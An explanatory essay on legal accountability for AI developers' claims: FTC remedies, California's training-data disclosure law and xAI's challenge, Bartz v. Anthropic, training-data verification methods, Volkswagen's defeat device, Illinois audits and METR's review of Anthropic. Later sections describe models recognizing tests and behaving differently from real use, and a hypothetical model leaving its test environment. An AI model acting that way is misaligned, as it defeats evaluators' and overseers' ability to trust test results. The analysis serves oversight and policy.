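The FTC is now investigating larger AI developers. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, according to the CBS News report *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The agency had begun the investigation that summer and reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies.

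Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. The agency said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic warned that the investigation could be costly and might force it to change how it designs its models. A demand for documents or testimony is not an accusation, and the FTC has not announced any finding that either company deceived consumers.

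Even if it does, it may have trouble making them pay. For decades the FTC used section 13(b) of the FTC Act to ask federal courts to order companies to return money to consumers. It obtained one such order, for $1.27 billion, against Scott Tucker, whose companies had misled borrowers about the cost of payday loans. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that section 13(b) permits only injunctions, so the FTC could not use it to recover the money.

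The FTC still has slower ways to obtain money. It can first win a case before its own administrative judge, then ask a court to order compensation for consumers if a reasonable person would have known that the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. It can also seek civil penalties, of up to $53,088 per violation in 2025, from a company that breaks an existing order or certain FTC rules. Workado paid nothing over its claim of 98% accuracy, but it risks a penalty for each new unsupported claim.

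For a developer that has never been under an FTC order, this greatly weakens deterrence. Suppose Larch gains $4 million from its false refusal rate and the FTC is certain to catch it. An order like Workado's would make Larch correct the figure and keep better records, but Larch could keep the $4 million unless the FTC also used the slower process. California can seek penalties and Larch's profits for a first violation, so a state lawsuit may deter the company more, even though each violation costs only $2,500.

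## Reports about training data: xAI's challenge to California's disclosure law

Workado could have avoided part of the FTC's complaint by telling customers nothing about its training data. Developers of generative AI no longer have that option in California, where Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), in force since January 1, 2026, requires them to publish a summary of their training data. xAI, the Elon Musk company that makes the chatbot Grok, has asked the federal courts to block the law. A victory for xAI could also weaken laws that require developers to report on safety.

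### What developers have to publish

AB 2013 covers anyone who builds or substantially modifies a generative AI system for the public and makes it available to Californians, even for free. It applies to systems released since January 2022 and, unlike SB 53, has no size threshold. It exempts systems used solely for security or for operating aircraft, and military systems available only to federal agencies. It does not cover models that a developer keeps for internal use.

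The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), lists 12 topics. For six of them, developers must name the sources or owners of their datasets, explain how the data serve the system's purpose, describe the types and number of data points, and say when they collected the data and first used them. For the other six, developers must say, for example, whether the datasets contain copyrighted material or personal information, whether they bought or licensed the datasets, and whether they used synthetic (software-generated) data.

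A developer that trained on much of the web will truthfully answer "yes" when asked whether its data includes copyrighted material or personal information. Its competitors will answer the same way, so readers learn little from the answer. A "no" would be more informative, but a single counterexample would disprove it.

The law requires a "high-level summary" without defining the term, and it allows general ranges for the amount of data. Crowell & Moring's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* says it is unclear whether a developer could simply state that it trained on a large corpus of internet text and images. An earlier draft would have required sample values from the datasets and a description of any cleaning, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2013 (Irwin)* (2024). The final version requires only the general characteristics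 of unlabeled data, and whether and why the developer cleaned the data.

AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own. Popular AI (2026) reports in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* that an Assembly committee identified the Unfair Competition Law as a likely way to enforce AB 2013, and that the state's Justice Department has requested money from that law's fund for enforcement. The attorney general could treat a missing summary as an "unlawful" business practice and a false one as "fraudulent".

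If Larch AI publishes no summary for Heron and a court counts one violation, the penalty is at most $2,500. But if a court ordered Larch to publish the summary and Larch deliberately ignored the order for 90 days, it could owe up to $540,000.

### The California statements and the European summary

OpenAI's California statement groups the data for all its systems into four broad sources, which are public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. According to the statement, the company began collecting data around 2018. xAI's statement also uses broad groups, such as public internet data and third-party material, according to Popular AI. An illustrator could not learn from either statement whether the company trained on a particular drawing, and would find at most a source and a collection period to investigate.

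The EU's template is more demanding. It covers a particular model and calls for the names of large public datasets and a list of the domains that supplied the most scraped content. The list should cover the top 10% of domains, or a smaller number for small companies. The illustrator could look for their website on such a list. OpenAI's European summary for GPT-6 Astra reveals more about that model than its California statement does, but it only sorts the crawled websites into categories, so it would not help the illustrator.

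The legal risk is also much greater in the EU, because the European Commission can fine developers who breach the duty to publish this summary. But neither California nor the EU requires a list of individual works, so a developer can comply without disclosing whether it used a particular author's book.

### xAI's trade-secret claim

xAI sued on December 29, 2025, calling AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). Its argument begins with the Takings Clause of the Constitution, which requires the government to pay for private property that it takes. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property of this kind.

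xAI argues in *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that the sources and sizes of its datasets, and its methods for cleaning them, are valuable because competitors do not know them. For example, it says that many developers get legal data from court websites, but one that also found good material in a less obvious place would lose its advantage if it had to name that place.

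AB 2013 requires developers to disclose their data sources and has no exemption for trade secrets. But xAI weakened its claim the day after suing, when it posted a statement "as a precaution" that it said "does not reveal its trade secrets". If this statement satisfies AB 2013, the law has taken nothing from xAI; otherwise, the loss depends on how much more detail California demands. The state says it wants only high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified any specific secret the company would have to publish.

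xAI's claim also depends partly on when it acquired its data. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court held that a company could not reasonably expect secrecy for data it submitted after a statute had warned that the government might disclose it. xAI stresses that it began investing in its datasets in early 2023, before legislators introduced the bill. But it released Grok-3 and Grok-4 in 2025, after the governor had signed the bill, so its claim is weaker for any data it acquired between the signing and those releases.

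### The compelled-speech claim

xAI also argues that California is violating the First Amendment by forcing it to speak. Courts use three tests for laws like this, which Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) explain in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*.

| Test | When courts use it | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Normally, when a law dictates the content of speech | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest; few laws pass |
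| *Central Hudson* | For commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary |
| *Zauderer* | For factual, uncontroversial disclosures in commercial speech | The disclosure is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome; most laws pass |

On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal of the federal court in central California refused to block enforcement while the case continued. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes the ruling at length. Bernal thought the summaries were likely commercial speech because they help people choose between AI models. A consumer might want to know, for instance, whether a developer had used certain medical data.

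xAI had argued that the law was really aimed at "biased" data and so at the views its models express. Bernal noted that this language came from a labor federation supporting the bill, and that nothing in the statute regulated what models say. He also rejected the claim that the law was too vague, observing that xAI had used the supposedly unclear word "dataset" with ease throughout its own complaint.

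Bernal applied the *Central Hudson* test instead of the more lenient *Zauderer* test because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside cases about misleading advertising. He concluded that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing" but had not shown that it was likely to win. The evidence might later show that the summaries were of little use to consumers or that California had asked for more than it needed.

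xAI argues that consumers care about how well a model performs, not about its ingredients. AI researchers supporting California have a good answer. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) quotes their warning that undisclosed data can conceal "benchmark contamination", which means that the training data included questions from a test. A model may then score well by remembering the answers, so even a customer who cares only about performance needs to know something about the data.

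But a typical AB 2013 summary is too general to reveal contamination, so this argument supports a more detailed law than California has. Requiring more detail would help customers but strengthen xAI's trade secret claim. If the law required less, it would protect the secrets, but California would find it harder to show that the law directly advances its purpose.

xAI appealed, and Bernal paused the case in his court. California's brief, quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026), calls the summaries "classic commercial speech". The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard arguments on November 18. Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where its power to demand information would end. The court had published no decision by November 28, and AB 2013 remained in force. The appeal concerns only whether to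 block the law temporarily, so the case could continue whichever side wins.

### What the appeal could mean for safety reports

The Ninth Circuit has already limited compelled reports in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). California had required social media companies to report how they moderated hate speech, misinformation and other disputed categories. The court found that these reports were not commercial speech and applied strict scrutiny. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask companies for facts about their products rather than judgments on contested questions.

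Recent litigation over climate reports fits this advice fairly well. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*, the Ninth Circuit let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy. The court temporarily blocked requirements to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, which involve more estimation.

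SB 53 requires developers to publish both facts and judgments. Heron's refusal rate is a fact about a product, whereas an assessment of catastrophic risk involves predictions and opinions. If the Ninth Circuit rules broadly for xAI, developers could use the decision to challenge SB 53's publication duties. If it rules narrowly, a requirement to publish test results would probably be easier to defend than one to publish a risk assessment.

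### Why lies are easier to punish than silence

Two Supreme Court cases about charity fundraisers show the difference between requiring disclosure and punishing fraud. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Court struck down a North Carolina law that made professional fundraisers tell potential donors what percentage of the money they collected had gone to charity. In *Madigan v. Telemarketing Associates* (2003), Illinois accused telemarketers of keeping 85% of donations while telling donors that a significant share would go to a veterans' charity. The Court unanimously let the fraud case proceed, but said that failing to mention the percentage would not by itself be fraud.

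The state has to justify requiring a company to speak because the requirement takes away the company's choice to stay silent, which a ban on lying does not do. The First Amendment also does not protect false or misleading commercial speech, so a court need not ask whether the state's interest outweighs the company's right to say it. Lies outside commerce have more protection. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), for example, the Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming to have won military medals.

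The appeal threatens California's power to punish omissions much more than its power to punish lies. Even if the courts struck down AB 2013, the state could still sue Larch for deception if it wrote "we train only on licensed books" while using pirated ones. It could probably also sue if Larch published what looked like a complete list of sources but left out a pirated library. But if Larch published nothing about its data, California would have no misleading statement to challenge. Customers would have to treat the silence as bad news, which many people in the disclosure experiments failed to do.

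### What Bartz v. Anthropic brought to light

A lawsuit over the data itself can reveal far more than a published summary. In August 2024, three authors sued Anthropic for copying their books. Documents and testimony described in the court's June 2025 ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic* showed that a founder of the company downloaded Books3, a collection of almost 200,000 pirated books, in early 2021. Anthropic later downloaded at least five million copies from the pirate site Library Genesis and at least two million from the Pirate Library Mirror. It eventually bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages.

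Judge William Alsup held that training on books was fair use and that Anthropic could scan books it had bought, but he did not excuse the pirated copies it had kept in a permanent library. Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated files and pay $1.5 billion for about 482,000 works, or roughly $3,100 each before legal fees. Copyright law allows damages from $750 per work up to $150,000 for willful infringement, so losing at trial could have cost Anthropic from about $360 million to more than $70 billion.

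The authors sued over copying, not over a false description of the data. A company could describe a pirate library as "publicly available internet text", and that would be literally true because anyone can download from it. But the phrase could still be a half-truth, because a reader would probably not guess that it meant pirated books.

The settlement also shows why a developer might lie about its sources. Suppose Larch has a pirated library and would owe $1.5 billion if it lost a lawsuit over it. If Larch names the library in its summary, it has a 90% chance of losing. If it hides the library, the chance falls to 30%, which reduces its expected loss by $900 million. To remove this advantage, a court that discovered the lie would have to impose an additional penalty of $3 billion. At $2,500 per violation, California would need to prove 1.2 million violations to reach that amount.

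Copyright suits expose only training data that someone owns and is willing to sue over. Courts also often keep evidence about training data confidential, as xAI points out in its motion. A lawsuit may reveal what a company downloaded without establishing what it trained on. The New York Times reported that Anthropic said, as part of the settlement, that it had not used pirated works to build any publicly released AI technology. To check a claim like this, an outsider would need a way to connect a finished model to its training data.

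### Checking a training record against saved models

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed such a method in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). It uses checkpoints, copies of a model that developers save at intervals during training. Larch could use it to show an inspector what it trained Heron on:

1. Before training, Larch commits to a random seed, a number from which its software derives the model's starting weights and the order of the data. It cannot later choose a seed that makes a false record look plausible.
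2. During training, Larch saves regular checkpoints and records which data it used between them.
3. Afterwards, the inspector receives the data, the code and the checkpoints, and confirms that the last checkpoint is the model Larch released.
4. For each interval, the inspector measures how well the checkpoints before and after it predict the text that Larch listed. A model temporarily remembers what it has just seen, so its errors should fall more on this text than on similar text it has not seen.
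5. The inspector repeats the training for a few intervals and checks that the result closely matches Larch's next checkpoint.

Suppose Larch trained a model on pirated novels between two checkpoints but listed licensed textbooks. Over that period, the model's average error on text it has not seen falls from 2.90 to 2.85 because the model is improving generally. Its error on text it has just trained on should fall further, perhaps to 2.80. If its error on the textbooks falls only to 2.85, the inspector has evidence that Larch did not use them.

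The memory test is useful because repeating the training takes a lot of computation. If a run has 100 equal intervals and Larch lied about five, repeating ten at random would take about a tenth of the original computation and have only a 42% chance of including any of those five. The memory test needs only a sample of text from each interval, so the inspector can apply it to all of them.

The researchers tested their method on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and on the Pythia models, whose developers published their data and checkpoints. The method detected every known attack on proof-of-learning, an earlier method, including attempts to invent a plausible training history. But it can miss small additions of data that may be enough to teach a model a hidden behavior. The inspector also needs access to the data and weights, which a developer like xAI would be very reluctant to hand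 over.

The method cannot show how a developer obtained its data either. A novel has the same words whether Larch bought it or downloaded it from a pirate site. Alsup's ruling depended on the difference between bought and pirated copies, and the evidence of how Anthropic obtained its copies came from its records and staff testimony, not its models.

### What later methods have achieved

Repeating a training run exactly is difficult because different chips round numbers slightly differently, and these differences grow during training. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) had the original trainer record certain rounding decisions so that an inspector repeating the run could copy them. They reproduced training exactly on three types of Nvidia chip, using models with up to 117 million parameters. With this method, an inspector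 no longer has to decide whether a small mismatch is innocent, but still has to see the training data.

A zero-knowledge proof could remove that problem, because it lets a developer prove that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the data. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh et al., 2024) describes a system of this kind. For an image model with 10 million parameters, each proof covered one training step on 16 images and took 15 minutes to produce and 130 milliseconds to check. Proving 100,000 such steps one after another would take almost three years. Even then, the proof would show only that the developer used the data it had committed to, and the developer could still have described that data falsely.

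Other methods need little or no help from the developer. Cooper and colleagues (2025) extracted almost the whole first Harry Potter book from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which is strong evidence that Meta trained the model on the book's text. But the model had not memorized most of the books they tested, so failing to extract a book does not show that a developer left it out of the training data. Membership inference tests are designed to detect subtler traces of a text in a model. Duan and colleagues (2024) found that these tests mostly did little better than random guessing on Pythia models.

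Outsiders have had more success tracing one model to another. Kuditipudi and colleagues (2025) relied on models remembering text seen late in training better than text seen early. A company that knows the order of its own training data can look for the same pattern in a competitor's model. In a test on more than 40 models adapted from Pythia and another open family, the match was too strong to be a coincidence in all but six cases. The method could expose a startup that claims to have trained its own model but instead modified someone else's.

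### Which claims anyone can check

| Larch's claim | Who could expose it if false | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "We did not train on this novel" | Outsiders, if Heron memorized it | Long passages that Heron reproduces |
| "We did not build Heron from another company's model" | The other company, if it knows its own data order | The pattern of what Heron remembers |
| "Code made up 30% of the training data" | Staff, or an inspector with full access | Data, checkpoints and repeated training |
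| "We bought every book we used" | Staff, or an opponent in a lawsuit | Receipts, download logs and testimony |
| "No instructions for making a pathogen were in the data" | Possibly nobody, if Larch left a few pages out of its records | Existing tests can miss small additions |
| "People wrote all of this text" | Possibly nobody, if the supplier kept no records | Tools for detecting AI-written text make too many mistakes |

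Only people with access to the company's records can check most of the claims in an AB 2013 summary, including those about code and purchased books. The statute does not require developers to keep those records. If Larch deletes its download logs and intermediate checkpoints after releasing Heron, an inspector who arrives a year later may be unable to verify claims that would have been easy to check at the time. Legislators could prevent this by requiring developers to keep these records for several years, which would reveal nothing to competitors and compel no public speech.

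## Misleading the tester: Volkswagen's emissions tests and the audit of AI developers

Outsiders can test some claims, but a company that knows how a test works may be able to cheat on it. Volkswagen cheated on American emissions tests for years. The scandal cost it billions of dollars, and two of its employees went to prison in the United States. AI developers will soon face more outside checks, because Illinois law will require audits of the largest ones and several companies have promised to bring in outside evaluators.

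### Cars that recognized the test

A carmaker cannot sell a new model in the United States without a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The application includes the carmaker's own test results and a description of any device that changes how the emissions controls work. The EPA refuses to certify a car with a "defeat device", which is a device that, without a good reason, weakens the controls in normal driving.

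In 2006, Volkswagen engineers were designing a diesel engine for the American market. They realized that they could not meet the strict new limit on nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful gases, with a car that enough Americans would want to buy. Volkswagen admitted in its *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* with the Justice Department that the engineers wrote software to cheat the emissions tests instead. Regulators test cars on rollers, following a published pattern of speeds. The software ran the emissions controls fully when it detected this pattern and cut them back on the road, where the cars sometimes emitted 35 times the legal limit.

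Some engineers objected that autumn. After hearing about the software in November, a supervisor in charge of engine development told the team to go ahead and, in substance, not to get caught.

In 2012 some of the cars broke down. Engineers suspected that the software was leaving them in test mode on the road, which strained the exhaust system. Two senior supervisors told the engineers to destroy the document explaining the problem. The engineers then made the software better at detecting tests by having it check the steering wheel, which stays still when a car is tested on rollers. Volkswagen added this feature to cars already on the road and told regulators and customers that the update was an improvement.

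Volkswagen's applications included a signed statement about the safety of its emissions controls, made "to the best of the Volkswagen Group's information and belief". This wording did not protect Volkswagen, because its supervisors knew about the software. Similar wording might have protected the president of ICS, who may not have known which of his company's logins used MFA.

### Seventeen months of false explanations

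The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, hoped to show European regulators that diesels could be clean. It commissioned West Virginia University to measure the emissions of three diesel cars on the road. Two of them were Volkswagens, which emitted up to about 40 times the limit.

Volkswagen learned of the results in March 2014. Its supervisors decided to hide the software from regulators "while appearing to cooperate". In October, employees told the California Air Resources Board that driving patterns and technical issues explained the difference. That December, Volkswagen began recalling about 500,000 cars for a supposed fix, but the board retested some of them in the spring and found that they still emitted too much.

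The board also asked about Volkswagen's larger diesel engines, which its subsidiary Audi had developed. On March 24, 2015, Audi employees said these engines did not have the same problem. The board approved the 2016 models the next day, although they had a defeat device too.

Regulators then threatened not to certify the 2016 models with the smaller engine. On August 18, supervisors approved a script for a meeting with the board that would have kept the software secret. At the meeting the next day, an employee disobeyed and revealed that some cars treated emissions differently during tests. Volkswagen admitted to the defeat device on September 3, and the EPA made the violation public two weeks later. In November, Volkswagen still denied that the larger engines had illegal software, but Audi conceded within weeks that they did.

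### What Volkswagen lost

Volkswagen pleaded guilty in March 2017 to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing goods by means of false statements. The obstruction charge arose because employees deleted documents when they expected an order to preserve them. The Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Sentenced in Connection with Conspiracy to Cheat U.S. Emissions Tests* reports that a federal judge in Detroit accepted the plea agreement. The table lists the main consequences in the United States.

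| Consequence | Amount or sentence |
|---|---|
| Buybacks, lease terminations and compensation for owners | More than $9.5 billion |
| Trust fund to reduce nitrogen oxide pollution | About $2.9 billion |
| Required investment in electric vehicles | $2 billion |
| Civil penalties | $1.5 billion |
| Criminal fine | $2.8 billion |
| Prison | 40 months for the engineer James Liang, seven years for the manager Oliver Schmidt |

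The payments add up to about $18.7 billion, or $32,000 for each of the roughly 585,000 cars. The total excludes smaller settlements with individual states and everything Volkswagen paid in other countries.

The buybacks resembled rescission, but owners received their cars' value just before the scandal, plus compensation, instead of the original price. This was reasonable because they had driven the cars for years. According to the FTC, most owners who completed a claim returned the car instead of having it repaired. The FTC had sued Volkswagen under section 13(b), which since *AMG* it can no longer use to recover money for consumers. A class action by owners would still be available.

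Under the federal sentencing guidelines, the starting point for Volkswagen's criminal fine was about $17.1 billion. Prosecutors took off about 20% for cooperation and then subtracted the $11 billion they estimated Volkswagen would pay to owners and the pollution trust. A company that compensates its victims may therefore pay a smaller fine, but prosecutors would have less to subtract if the victims were hard to identify, as they might be after an AI accident.

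The Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* announced charges against six executives and employees. The department said Liang had already pleaded guilty and admitted helping to design the software. Most of the others were in Germany, which generally does not extradite its citizens to the United States. In 2025 a German court sentenced two former Volkswagen managers to prison and gave two others suspended sentences.

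### Why the threat of losses did not deter

Suppose that cheating earned Volkswagen an extra $3,000 per car. If getting caught meant losing $32,000 per car, even a 10% chance of being caught would have made cheating unprofitable on average. But managers probably expected to lose much less.

The law allowed fines of up to $37,500 per car, but regulators had usually settled for far less. In 1998, seven makers of truck engines paid $83.4 million in civil penalties for using defeat devices in about 1.3 million engines, or about $64 per engine, although they also had to spend much more on cleaner engines. In 2014, Hyundai and Kia paid a $100 million penalty for overstating the fuel economy of about 1.2 million cars. Volkswagen later cited that case when German investors sued it for failing to warn them about the scandal. If the penalty had been $100 per car, Volkswagen would have profited from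 cheating even if it had been certain to get caught.

Deterrence depends on the penalty that managers expect, so a high legal maximum deters little if regulators have never come close to imposing it. The first penalties under SB 53 and the EU's AI Act may matter more than the maximums, because developers will use them to estimate the penalty for a later lie.

Volkswagen's incentives changed after the road tests. In April 2014, a company task force told a supervisor how large the fines per car could be, but Volkswagen had already sold hundreds of thousands of cars. Suppose confessing would have cost $10 billion and later exposure $15 billion. Continuing to lie would then have been cheaper on average if the chance of exposure was below two thirds. Kaplow and Shavell's theory suggests that a large, published discount for confessing could have made confession the cheaper choice. Managers also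 had their own jobs and freedom to protect, while the company would pay most of the costs.

A test Volkswagen did not control, a regulator that could keep its new cars off the market, and an employee who disobeyed orders eventually exposed the company. The road tests alone were not enough, since Volkswagen kept lying for 17 months after it learned of them. AI regulators mostly lack the board's power to withhold approval, because neither SB 53 nor the AI Act requires developers to get approval before releasing a general-purpose model. Volkswagen employees had objected internally since 2006 without stopping the fraud, which is a reason to protect AI developers' staff when they report problems outside the company.

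### When a model behaves differently under test

Suppose Larch AI programs Heron to use an extra filter whenever it detects an account belonging to an outside laboratory. If Larch then publishes the laboratory's results as a description of the ordinary product, it is in Volkswagen's position. Larch would be in much the same position if it had discovered the difference by accident and published the results anyway.

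But a language model can also learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it. Some models from 2026 show signs of recognizing tests, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes.

Suppose Larch honestly measures a refusal rate of 98%, while Heron refuses only 91% of similar requests from real users. The published figure misleads customers, but Larch has not lied. An investor could not prove scienter, and SB 53 exempts statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. Even the hospital's contract with Larch might not help, because it warrants that Larch ran the tests properly and reported the results accurately, and Larch did both. The hospital would need a separate warranty about how Heron behaves in use. Investors suing under Section 11 would be in a better position because they would not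 have to prove fault.

Larch is innocent only until it has good reason to suspect a difference between its test results and real use. If it compared 500 test requests with 500 similar requests from real users and found a gap of seven percentage points, that gap would be almost five times the typical random variation. A manager who saw that result and kept advertising the 98% figure would be reckless at best.

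A rule that punishes only knowing or reckless statements therefore gives Larch a reason not to compare its model's behavior in tests with its behavior in use. Legislators could require developers to make this comparison and report the difference. An outside auditor could also make it, given access to enough records of real use. To protect privacy, Larch could first remove users' names and other identifying details, although this might also remove clues that a model uses to distinguish a real request from a test.

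### Illinois's annual audit

In July 2026 Illinois enacted the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which requires large frontier developers to have an audit every year. The California and New York laws do not require audits, as KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) explains. The Act defines large frontier developers by the same computing and revenue thresholds as SB 53. Their annual audits must start on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later.

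Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's central section. That section requires developers to publish safety information and follow their own frameworks, and it bans false statements, as California's law does. If Larch were large enough to need an audit, its auditor would therefore have to consider whether Larch had published its report on time and whether the 98% refusal rate was true.

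The auditor must have relevant expertise, including experience working with specialists in frontier AI safety. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make the auditor's payment depend on the result. The auditor must describe its methods, the information it reviewed, any serious departures from the law and any conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs the report, so at least one identifiable person takes responsibility for it.

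The Act gives the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require the auditor to read these on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking. But the Act does not expressly let the auditor test a model or interview staff. If Larch allowed only a review of documents, the auditor would be relying on results that the company had produced itself, much as the EPA did before the road tests.

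Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but it generally has to explain what kind of information it removed and why. Even the attorney general seems to be entitled only to a redacted copy under the Act. This could be a serious weakness if the redacted material includes the evidence that a statement was false.

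According to Latham & Watkins (2026), only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer that expected a damaging audit might prefer to skip it and pay $1 million. But customers and investors would notice the missing report and might assume the worst.

### Auditors under the White House accord

Some developers should have outside auditors well before 2028. In September 2026, several signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). The signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

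The law firm Arnold & Porter describes the accord's commitments as voluntary in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). A company that breaks one does not face a penalty like the one in Illinois. But if the company falsely tells customers that it has an independent auditor, the FTC or a state could sue it for deception. The FTC has brought such cases against companies that falsely claimed to take part in Privacy Shield, a voluntary program for protecting Europeans' personal data.

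Anthropic has begun giving METR what it calls "employee-like access". It is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic argues that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors, but that evaluators can examine what it withholds and publish their conclusions. This could give the public much better information than a system card does, but only if the evaluators can trust what Anthropic shows them.

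### Lying to an auditor

American securities law makes it illegal to lie to a company's financial auditor, even in private. The SEC's Rule 13b2-2 bars a company's officers and directors from making materially false or misleading statements to an accountant in connection with an audit, or from leaving out a material fact if the omission would make their statements misleading. Since 2003 the rule has also barred officers, directors and people acting under their direction from coercing, manipulating or misleading the auditor if they knew or should have known that this could make the company's financial statements materially misleading.

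The rule applies to individuals, who may fear a personal penalty more than a fine on their employer. It also applies before anyone has relied on the audit. If a finance director shows the auditor a forged invoice, the SEC can act even if no investor has lost money.

Suppose Larch's chief executive tells a safety auditor that no model has left its test environment, although Heron did so in March. Rule 13b2-2 would probably not cover this lie, because it applies to misleading accountants in connection with financial statements and SEC filings. No AI law appears to contain an equivalent rule. The Illinois General Assembly gave auditors a right of access but did not create a separate offense of misleading them.

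Illinois's general ban on false statements might fill part of the gap. It does not mention publication, so it could cover what Larch tells its auditor in private, provided the statement is about catastrophic risk or compliance with Larch's framework. However, under the Act only the company would pay a penalty, of at most $1 million for a first violation, and not its chief executive. The European Commission can fine developers that mislead it or refuse access for an evaluation, but this power does not clearly cover lies to an auditor the developer hired.

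The legal risk is greater if the tester works for the American government. Knowingly and willfully making a materially false statement to a federal agency is a crime, usually punishable by up to five years in prison. A developer could therefore face prosecution for telling a government tester a lie that might carry no specific penalty if told to a private evaluator. Legislators could remove this difference by extending the wording of Rule 13b2-2 to safety auditors and the executives who deal with them.

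### What METR could confirm

METR's October review of Anthropic's August risk report shows how much an evaluator can learn from a company's own account. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned Anthropic models was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

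The reviewers saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, which led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a review of a single document can therefore correct an impression given by the published version.

However, the reviewers could not check that document against Anthropic's logs. They could judge whether its conclusions followed from its evidence, but they were unlikely to notice a wrong figure. Closer access makes such checks possible. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

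Preparing for an evaluator can also expose mistakes. While gathering records for METR in August, Anthropic found transcripts that its earlier search had missed. These revealed a fourth incident beyond the three it had already disclosed, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). When Casar asked whether the company could rule out other incidents, it could not truthfully have said yes. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity.

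The main limitation of METR's November assessment was Anthropic's redactions. METR's agreement with Anthropic let it disclose that material was missing and whether its findings depended significantly on that material. This right is valuable because it lets readers know they are not seeing the whole case. But METR also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers cannot examine that evidence, so they have to trust METR's judgment about which interpretation is right.

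Safety claims are also hard to audit because they are much less precise than emissions limits. Road tests could show that a Volkswagen emitted 40 times the legal amount, but no instrument measures whether catastrophic risk is "low". Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that companies rarely make structured claims that an auditor can clearly confirm or refute, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. She worries that people are talking about audits that the science cannot yet support.

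Her objection applies mainly to judgments about overall risk. An auditor can still confirm how many incidents the logs contain, which model version a laboratory tested and whether a filter was on. Many of the false statements that a court could punish are about facts like these.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

A developer that pays its auditor can reward a favorable report by hiring the same firm again. Illinois forbids payment that depends on the result of an audit, but it does not stop a developer from choosing a friendlier auditor the following year. Suppose Larch pays its auditor $2 million a year, and the auditor expects to lose five years of fees, or $10 million, if it reports that Larch's refusal rate is false. If there is a one-in-three chance that someone else will expose the lie, approving the figure is unprofitable only if the auditor expects exposure to bring more than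 $30 million in damages and other losses.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that changing who pays auditors can make their reports considerably more honest. Industrial plants there normally chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, randomly assigned auditors to some plants and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. They also had other inspectors repeat some of the auditors' measurements, and later rewarded auditors for accuracy. These auditors were much less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard, and the plants reduced their pollution.

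The researchers introduced several changes together, so the experiment does not show how much random assignment would achieve alone. Pollution is also easier to recheck than an AI developer's internal controls. Illinois could still try something similar. It already charges large developers for the cost of administering the Act, and it could collect audit fees the same way and assign the auditors itself.

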